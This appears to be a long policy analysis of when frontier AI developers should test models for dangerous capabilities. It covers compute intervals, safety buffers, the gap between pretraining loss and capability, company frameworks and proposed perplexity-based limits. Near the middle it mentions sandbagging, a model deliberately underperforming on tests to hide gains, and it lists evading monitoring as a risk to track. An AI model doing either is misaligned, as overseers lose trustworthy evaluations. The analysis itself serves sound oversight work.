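Researchers have disagreed for years about how much a model changes over one compute interval. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists tasks on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations.

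Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets credit only when every digit of a sum is correct, small improvements on each digit produce a sudden rise in its score, as in the 100-step example. With partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92 percent of the claimed abrupt gains in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match with the right answer.

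Their criticism convincingly explains many test results. It also gives developers a practical way to get earlier warning, since partial credit can reveal progress while the final score is still zero. But scoring partial progress does not make the harm gradual. An attacker who completes 99 of 100 steps has usually not broken into the network, so for a dangerous task the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters.

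### What loss does not measure

Loss measures what a model learns in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. They also fine-tune it on examples, connect it to tools and let it use more computing power while it works on an answer. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. He still values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

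The Japanese website oaoage lists figures from Kaplan's article that show how much later training can add. The table's index, AECI, is Anthropic's measure of a model's overall ability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained the reasoning models o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

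These numbers give a rough estimate of the increase in effective compute that the later training was equivalent to. This assumes that the index rises by the same amount whenever effective compute grows by the same factor, and that GPT-4.5's 10 extra points came from pretraining alone. If those 10 points took a fourfold increase in effective compute, o3's 22 points were equivalent to a 21-fold increase. If they took a tenfold increase, o3's gain was equivalent to an increase of about 160-fold. Both estimates are far above Anthropic's sixfold buffer, yet a developer that tracked only loss would have seen almost no change.

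Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models still became much more capable during those years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well several trend lines for four measures of ability predict data left out of the fit. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

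In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist examined the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The best score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, mainly because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. On nostalgebraist's reading, each company may have sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, the ability gained per unit of pretraining compute can change suddenly at one company but not at another, and an interval that was safe before the change may be too wide after it.

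Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the progress in openly downloadable models is not reflected in lower pretraining loss. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's index rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent), so roughly half of the improvement came from something other than lower loss. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov is unsure whether it also holds for the leading companies' private models.

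### The earlier estimates of gains after training

Researchers had tried to express such improvements in terms of compute before reasoning models existed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, reviewed published techniques in five groups:

- teaching a model to use tools, such as a web browser
- better prompts
- programs that organise a model's work, for example by dividing up a task
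- choosing the best of several answers
- generating better data for fine-tuning

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates the compute-equivalent gain from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as prompting methods and tool use. This gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve a test score by the same amount. It was more than 5 for most of the techniques and more than 20 for some. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

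One typical technique could therefore improve a model by more than a fourfold interval of compute would, and one of the strongest could improve it by more than a sixfold buffer would. But each estimate applied to a particular test, and Davidson and colleagues worked from published results instead of running their own experiments. The gains from two techniques may also overlap, so a developer cannot simply multiply them.

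Anthropic and Google allowed for such gains by also counting months of fine-tuning. Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it used calendar time because it did not yet have a metric for these improvements. A count of months doesn't reflect differences in the rate of progress, and a company may make far more progress in the six months when it first trains a reasoning model than in the next six.

The computing power used to run a model creates a similar difficulty. A model that works longer on a problem may solve it without further training, and models differ in how well they use the extra time. An assessment with a small computing budget can therefore underestimate what the same model could do for someone willing to pay for more.

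### Faster pretraining in 2026

Pretraining loss began to fall much faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to Pachocki's figures for 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

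A scaling law would normally predict smaller gains from each successive fourfold increase in compute, because each one removes a share of the remaining reducible loss, which keeps shrinking. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, the first fourfold increase above 10²⁵ operations lowers the loss by 0.030, and the next lowers it by 0.024. A sharp acceleration therefore suggests that OpenAI greatly increased its compute, its efficiency or both.

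In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation than a lasting change of pace, arguing that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, in much the same way. gw says OpenAI then caught up by training a few larger models in quick succession. This would be reassuring about the long-term trend but not about intervals, because a single new model could bring several intervals' worth of progress.

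Part of the change might also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though he doubts it himself. He also notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little text for the test. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 10 percent fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11 percent even if the model predicts the text exactly as well as before. That is several times the effect of a sixfold increase in compute, so a developer that changes tokenizers must correct for it.

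The loss departed from its trend, but general measures of ability, such as Epoch's index, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note in which METR researchers suggest this could be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning. They present this as a hypothesis, and the note received less review than their usual reports.

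Loss and ability have therefore each changed without a matching change in the other. Before 2026, OpenAI's models improved greatly while their loss hardly changed. In 2026 their loss fell quickly, but there was no matching break in Epoch's index. The jump from complete failure to complete success on Zero Energy happened that same year, so a steady overall index is little protection against a sudden change in one dangerous skill.

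### How uncertain the conversion to compute is

Nobody outside OpenAI can convert its published losses into multiples of effective compute, partly because the lowest possible loss on its test text is unknown. Suppose the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.85, which would take about four months at the pace since February 2026. If the lowest possible loss is 0.50, and the loss above that level shrinks with compute at the rate Hoffmann and colleagues found, effective compute has increased 2.4-fold. If the lowest possible loss is 0.70, it has increased 6.5-fold. Under a fourfold rule, a new assessment would be due only in the second case.

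OpenAI can compare its models with its own baselines, but it would still have to estimate how much its training methods have improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, a company that trained a model of the same cost a year later would have gained a factor of 2.8 in effective compute, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A fourfold interval is well within that range.

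Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured such gains directly. They trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Because the models had learned from different data, their losses were not comparable, so Patel and Han compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better models helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two effects were mostly independent, so the combined gain was about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

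Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about one fifty-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Patel and Han warn that carefully selecting data may help small models more than large ones. They also think the main benefit of better model designs was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot measure.

Some methods work much better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A developer that measured this technique in small experiments would record a 10 percent gain, even though its next large model would change by a full fourfold interval. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which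 would keep this error small, and he asks them to publish the data.

Counting actual operations would avoid these estimates but would miss most of the progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, including models that advanced the state of the art. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, so the move from Grok 4 to any of those models would count as a decrease if measured by operations alone.

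## From compute intervals to calendar dates and judgement

Google dropped its sixfold interval in February 2025, OpenAI its doubling rule two months later, and Anthropic its fourfold interval in February 2026. These companies now decide when to assess a model based mainly on whether they are about to release it and whether it seems much more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic has also promised reports at regular dates, and rules in Europe and California add a few more.

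### Release as the main trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless OpenAI has already addressed the risks at that threshold. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and AI agents that only its staff use if they are substantially more capable than existing systems. A change in how people can use an old model, which the doubling rule did not cover, can also require a new assessment, for example if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune the model or publishes its parameters.

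Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. A group of company leaders reviews the results and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

Google reached a similar rule in stages. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind planned to test its most powerful models "regularly", and to test any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google tied the assessment to the first external release of a new frontier model, and planned to assess later versions if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

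Version 3.1, from April 2026, requires a full assessment of later versions of a model only if Google also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Staff can therefore skip a full assessment when a model has only become better at something like translation. But they have to judge how dangerous an improvement might be before fully assessing it, and they may run lighter versions of the early warning tests to help.

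Under version 3.4 of its policy, dated July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Multiples of effective compute now appear only in a footnote that illustrates what a doubled rate of AI progress would mean.

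### Models in training and internal use

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to test models at intervals during training. Under a rule based on releases, a company can finish a training run before it tests the model, so the step is as large as whatever that run adds. In the earlier example of a company going from 1 to 10 units of effective compute, Anthropic's old rule required a test at 4 units, but under a release rule the company might not test until 10.

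The newer policies partly fill this gap. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, staff choose and assess a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. Google looks for large changes in ability after each round of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Version 3.0 of its policy also listed the end of pretraining as a possible time for these checks, but version 3.1 mentions only post-training.

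Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The rule covers risks from models acting against their developers' intentions and from AI that automates research. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes that determination, which could be well after its staff start using the model.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
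|---|---|---|---|
| Former interval | 2x | 6x, and three months of fine-tuning | 4x, or six months of improvements |
| New model | Assessment before release | Assessment before first external release | Published analysis on release if significantly more capable |
| Updated model | Assessment if the increase in ability is unexpectedly significant | Assessment if the increase could undermine the case that risk is acceptable | Same rule as for a new model |
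| Before release | Checkpoint chosen using forecasts | Checks after post-training runs | Published analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk |
| Regular date | None | None | Risk Report every three to six months |

Google still uses a safety buffer but no longer gives its size. It sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its critical levels, to allow for a model reaching a critical level before the next assessment. Staff may test more often or adjust the alerts if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. But without a size for the buffer or a maximum interval between assessments, outsiders cannot check whether the buffer is larger than the interval.

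### The companies' reasons

OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training, so it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that staff could repeat quickly. This is a good reason to stop relying on training compute, but OpenAI did not connect it with the doubling rule. The framework's change log lists 12 major changes, but not the removal of that rule.

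Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presents version 2.0 as a set of stronger security protocols. The change log in version 3.1 gives only a date for version 2.0, with no reason for dropping the sixfold interval.

When Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in 2024, it said that specific testing methods can become outdated as research advances. In 2026 it added that AI was developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Its main reason for rewriting the policy, though, was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may justify its refusal to promise to pause even if its rivals continue. It is a weaker reason to drop a testing interval, since a company can test its models on schedule whatever its rivals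 do, although the tests take time and staff.

### The European and Californian rules

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests at suitable trigger points between full assessments. They may define these points by training compute, time, stage of development or other measures, so a company could still choose to test at every doubling of compute. They also agree to update the risk report for each of their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

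OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies these rules. Its examples of trigger points are the release of an updated model and any reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed. Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the report on each of its most capable models, but this decision need not lead to new tests. It will not update the report if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

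METR's (2025) template for companies writing a framework under the Code has one section on the timing of assessments and another on estimated timelines to higher levels of risk. A company that forecasts when it will reach the next risk level can plan its tests around that date, but the tests will be mistimed if the forecast is wrong.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. The law sets no testing interval, so each company decides in its framework when to test.

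Both sets of rules use compute to determine which models they cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶. If Sam McCandlish's figure for most of the Claude models released in 2026 includes all of their training, those models fall below California's threshold, even though some advanced the state of the art.

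### What each trigger misses when progress speeds up

Anthropic's footnote on doubled progress shows how calendar and compute triggers differ. In its example, developers triple both their compute and the efficiency of their methods each year, so effective compute grows ninefold a year. At double that rate of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold in one year, which would otherwise take two.

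| | 9x a year | 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in three months | 1.7x | 3x |
| Growth in six months | 3x | 9x |
| Time to grow 2x | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Time to grow 4x | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time to grow 6x | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

At the slower rate, a test every six months is stricter than Anthropic's old fourfold interval. At the faster rate, effective compute grows ninefold between tests, well beyond the sixfold buffer that Anthropic once aimed for. A compute trigger adjusts automatically, since at the faster rate effective compute grows fourfold in half the time. It fails when models improve in ways that effective compute does not capture, just as the loss of OpenAI's reasoning models did not reflect how much they had improved.

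A more extreme case appears in OpenAI's thresholds, where one sign of "critical" self-improvement is that AI lets the company make a generation's worth of progress, such as the gain from o1 to o3, in about four weeks and sustain that pace for several months. A model could then be six generations ahead of the last one assessed by the time of a six-monthly review. OpenAI says it would halt further development at this level until it had specified suitable safeguards, but staff would have to recognize the acceleration well before the next review.

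A judged trigger can respond to any kind of improvement, including one that nobody thought to measure. Staff who tried o1 would have seen that it was much better than GPT-4o, even though the two models had the same loss. Google also compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than just the previous version, to guard against a series of improvements that each seem too small to matter.

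But people have to notice the change, and general tests may miss a sudden gain in one dangerous skill. The risks OpenAI says it is studying include "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse in a test than it would in real use. A sandbagging model could hide the improvement that should lead to a full assessment. Terms like "material" and "significantly" also leave the decision to a company that may be eager to release its model.

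There is still a good case for flexibility. Outsiders can misuse a model once they have access to it, so testing just before release makes sense for that risk. A company that releases a better model every two months would also test more often under a release rule than under a fourfold interval, unless progress were extremely fast. The three-month schedule that Anthropic abandoned in 2024 had left its staff too little time to improve their tests.

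Medical regulators also let drug developers choose and adjust the dose steps, but the European Medicines Agency wants developers to state beforehand the largest multiple by which the dose or exposure may rise. None of the three AI companies' newer policies has an equivalent maximum.

### Limits based on perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a return to a measured scale. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity is another way to express a model's loss:

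perplexity = *e*^loss

Perplexity describes how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.46, and a loss of 0.70 to about 2.01.

As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also called for limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to have safeguards in place before each step up.

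These limits would work like the holds in a reactor start-up. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks at the pace METR's researchers measured after February 2026, compared with about 11 months at the earlier pace. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear within this range, so even limits spaced 0.02 apart might be too far apart to separate one major new ability from the next.

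In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three problems with using loss as a limit, summarised in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. They could change how they train a model, at almost no cost, so that its loss looks worse but the model is no less useful. Changing the tokenizer could have a similar effect. The 11 percent rise in the earlier example would turn a loss of 0.69 into 0.77, which is back on the permitted side of a 0.70 limit. An auditor could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but a deliberate change in training would be harder to detect.

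The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for success, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also reports Anthropic's concern that companies waiting at a limit could use the time to develop better training methods. The next training run might then be a larger step than it would have been without the wait.

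The first objection is strongest against a limit that uses loss alone, and Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan recommends also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers people fear, but each needs its own tests, and companies would have to agree on how to score them.

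### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers needed to slow down so that safety work could catch up. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation that included speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without people in control. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), he proposed a legal restriction of 60 to 90 days on AI self-improvement.

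Anthropic has begun with a shorter restriction of its own, which it calls an experiment. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. This is a true hold because it comes after one step and before staff use the result to take the next. But 14 days is short for a thorough assessment, which Anthropic hoped in 2024 to complete within about a month. It might be enough only for automated tests and the first results from slower ones.

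The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had adopted a higher standard than it currently met for security and for alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

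Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him saying the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Restarting therefore depends on progress as well as the date, as it does at a reactor hold. But Anthropic decides whether it has made enough progress, while government inspectors check the operator's decision at an American reactor.

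In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's plans a step in the right direction but wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believe making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. The six-week delay is very short by that standard, but it could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make its next model harder to steal.

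## Working out an interval for a training run

A developer returning to a compute interval would have to decide how wide to make it. In its 2023 reasoning, Anthropic compared the interval with the buffer. A fuller calculation also has to include training that continues during the tests and better ways of using the model that people find afterwards.

### Adding growth and later gains

Let *r* be the interval between tests and *b* the buffer, as before. Let *g* be the factor by which effective compute grows while staff run the tests. Let *m* be the gain that people later get from the same model through better prompts, tools or fine-tuning, expressed as a multiple of compute. In the worst case, the last clean test came just below the alarm level, and the model stays below the dangerous level only if

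*r* × *g* × *m* ≤ *b*

With a fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer, *g* × *m* can be at most 1.5.

Only gains that the tests missed count towards *m*. In 2023, Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if further work with the best methods then known could make it dangerous for less than 1 percent of the cost of training it. A test that met this standard would already include those methods, so *m* would cover only gains from methods that people discover later.

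### A run that reaches its test mark on day 60

The figures in this example are invented. A developer's last assessed model had an effective compute of 1 unit, just below the alarm level, and danger begins at 6 units. The new run uses the same methods and a constant number of chips, so it adds 1 unit every 15 days and reaches the fourfold mark, 4 units, on day 60.

Staff test a saved copy for 30 days while training continues. This length is realistic, since METR (2024) designed an example protocol for testing AI autonomy that a small team could complete in around a month. By day 90 the run has grown from 4 units to 6, so *g* is 1.5 and the product is 4 × 1.5 = 6. The results arrive on the day the model reaches the dangerous level, so a one-day delay would make them late.

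Suppose someone later finds a technique worth a fivefold increase in compute, which is modest by the estimates of Davidson and colleagues. The product becomes 4 × 1.5 × 5 = 30, five times the buffer. To stay within the sixfold buffer, the developer would need an interval of 6 / (1.5 × 5) = 0.8, which is impossible because the test would have to come before the run had matched the previous model.

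| Interval | Training during tests | *g* | *m* | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | Continues | 1.5 | 1 | 6x |
| 4x | Continues | 1.5 | 5 | 30x |
| 4x | Pauses | 1 | 5 | 20x |
| 2x | Continues | 2 | 5 | 20x |
| 2x | Pauses | 1 | 5 | 10x |
| 1.2x | Pauses | 1 | 5 | 6x |

Pausing training during the tests cuts the buffer needed from 30x to 20x. Halving the interval without pausing does no better than pausing, because the run reaches the twofold mark on day 30, and another 30 days of training then doubles the compute. In a run at constant speed, a month of testing without a pause matters most near the beginning, and by day 240 it would add only an eighth to the compute already used.

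*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast to develop AI, separates the risk of training a stronger system from the risk that builds up each month the current one is in the world. A pause prevents the training risk while it lasts, but the risk from the current system keeps building up.

The developer could also run quick automated tests first, and pause training for slower tests if the results looked worrying. If the quick tests took 3 days, *g* would be only 1.05. But the decision to pause would then depend on the quick tests alone. The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated tests often give an incomplete picture of a model's abilities, and that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning.

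### Dealing with later gains

People can exceed a fivefold gain by combining techniques, but the gains usually overlap. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text helped as much on a test of school mathematics as a fivefold increase in compute. Also having the model answer each question many times and choosing its most common answer raised the total only to sixfold. On science questions, the same addition raised it from fivefold to twelvefold.

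The developer can keep *m* small by retesting the finished model whenever methods improve. It then needs a buffer only for the gains between tests, which was the purpose of Anthropic's original three-month schedule. Davidson and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer could use a smaller buffer if it monitored how customers were using and modifying its model and could cut off risky uses.

Neither approach works if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it for anyone to download, because the developer cannot take it back. The buffer therefore has to be much larger for an open model than for one that stays on the company's own computers.

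### How many assessments a thousandfold rise would take

Smaller intervals require more assessments. The next table assumes that each assessment stops training for 30 days. Without these pauses, a thousandfold rise would take about 3.1 years at the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example.

| Interval | Assessments | Total pause | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 38 | 1,140 days | 99% |
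| 2x | 10 | 300 days | 26% |
| 4x | 5 | 150 days | 13% |
| 6x | 4 | 120 days | 10% |

These delays are upper estimates, because some assessments would fall between training runs. Even so, moving from a sixfold to a fourfold interval adds only one assessment, while moving from twofold to 1.2-fold adds 28 and lengthens the whole rise by more than half. The 1.2-fold interval, which a developer with a sixfold buffer would need to cover a fivefold later gain, is therefore hardly practical. A developer would do better to improve its elicitation or build a larger buffer into its tests.

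Doubling also gives the developer a second chance if a test fails to raise the alarm. Suppose a test misses one dangerous model in five, and training pauses during tests. With a sixfold buffer and a fourfold interval, the next test after a miss could come at almost 16 times the alarm level, well past the dangerous level. With a twofold interval, at least two tests always fall between the alarm level and the dangerous level, so the chance that both miss is 4 percent instead of 20. This assumes the two failures are independent. If both tests use the same poor prompts, the second may well fail for the same reason.

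### Published calculations

Researchers have calculated how late tests might detect a danger, which is closely related to how often developers should run them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place all dangers on one scale and give the tests a detection rate at each level. If the rate is a constant *k*, the chance that the tests have still not revealed a crossing when the model is *d* units past the threshold is

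exp(−*kd*)

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. Tests with a low detection rate detect the crossing 1.5 units late on average and have a little under a 10 percent chance of missing it entirely. Quadrupling the detection rate cuts the average delay to 0.5 units. If the weaker tests become much less sensitive above level 6, because nobody has written harder ones, the chance of missing the crossing entirely rises to 40 percent. Frequent testing is of little use if the tests do not cover the levels just above the threshold.

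*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses data on real models to simulate what happens when testers cannot afford the hardest tasks. The simulation updates the models' abilities every three months from 2025 to 2030, assuming that the length of task they can complete doubles about every seven months, or rises by about 35 percent per update. When testers cut their budget by dropping the hardest tasks, those using a weighted average of success rates detect the threshold crossing late or miss it. Testers who fit a curve to success rates at different task lengths still detect it on time, even with large cuts.

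METR's protocol comes closer to a rule for choosing the next step. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take people, with each level about four times as long as the one below, and adds up a model's average success rates across the levels. The model's time horizon is 4^*L* minutes, where *L* is that total. A model with success rates of 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent on the first five levels, and 0 percent on all higher levels, has an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

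The developer then adjusts this score for any planned increase in compute and for later elicitation, and compares the result with a threshold. METR judged that a model with a horizon under an hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold scale-up. This method ties the permitted step to a measurement of the current model, unlike the companies' fixed intervals. But METR described the one-hour bound as very conservative and gave no rule for models above it. GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, is presumably far above that bound.

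Outside reviewers have also begun to check whether companies allow for both compute and improvements after training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the Emirati company G42 half marks for the frequency of its tests, because it had a six-month schedule but no interval based on effective compute. It gave G42 no marks for explaining how its assessments allowed for improvements after training.

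### A ladder of shrinking steps

A developer could try three rules from the other fields on the same run. In these examples, the run still adds 1 unit every 15 days, but the developer no longer knows where danger begins.

The traditional percentages for dose increases would put the first four tests at 2, 3.3, 5 and 7 units, on days 30, 50, 75 and 105. If the first test took 30 days, it would still be running when the second was due, so training would have to pause. Covering a thousandfold rise would take 22 tests, 18 of them at steps of 33 percent.

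To set such a ladder sensibly, the developer must know roughly how far the starting point is from danger. Cancer researchers estimate this from the lethal dose in mice, which usually gives a fair idea of the human limit. AI developers have smaller models, but no established way to estimate from their results how much compute would make a larger model dangerous. They must also decide whether each new model starts again with a doubling. If it does, the largest step comes just after the most capable model so far, where the developer knows least.

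*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposed a version that avoids this problem. Developers would run automated tests at exponentially shorter intervals as a new model approached the performance of the last leading one, and would stop training if the results jumped. They would also try new methods in a much smaller run first. The FAA similarly advises flight testers to use smaller speed increments beyond the highest speed already flown.

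A developer already knows enough to follow most of this plan, because it can measure when a new model matches an old one. But the small trial run may be misleading if a method works much better at large scale. Hillebrandt also suggested fixed figures, with the shorter intervals starting at 10²² operations and no training beyond 10²⁶, but such figures go out of date as methods improve.

### Half the remaining distance

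Reactor operators approaching criticality move no more than half the predicted remaining distance. For compute, halving the distance on a logarithmic scale makes more sense, which means multiplying compute by the square root of the remaining ratio. If the lowest credible forecast puts the threshold at 16 times the compute of the last assessed model, the first step is 4x, which leaves a remaining ratio of 4. The next two steps are 2x and about 1.4x.

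| Test | Step | Level at test | Day | Level 30 days later without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4x | 4 | 60 | 6 |
| 2 | 2x | 8 | 120 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.41x | 11.3 | 170 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 1.19x | 13.5 | 202 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 1.09x | 14.7 | 220 | 16.7 |

Without a pause in training, the model would pass the forecast threshold before the fifth test finished. The developer would have to pause training during at least the later tests, or stop taking steps once the remaining factor was too small to justify another assessment.

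The rule also needs a forecast that becomes more accurate as the model approaches the threshold, because each step leaves less room for error. If the forecast is 16 units and training pauses for each test, the first step is safe if the true threshold is above 4 units, the second only if it is above 8, and the third only if it is above 11.3. Forecasts do improve this way in a reactor, because each new neutron count gives a better prediction.

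AI developers do not have a comparable measurement. Anthropic promised in 2023 to make internal forecasts before each run, including the likelihood of reaching the next level of risk, but said the forecasts would only inform its leaders. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's abilities or reliably forecast those of future models. If a developer repeats its original guess at every hold, the halfway rule produces ever smaller steps towards a number that may be wrong.

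### Extrapolating test scores

Flight-test engineers extend a trend in their measurements to estimate where flutter will begin. A developer could do the same with test scores and base its next step on the lower end of the estimate's error range.

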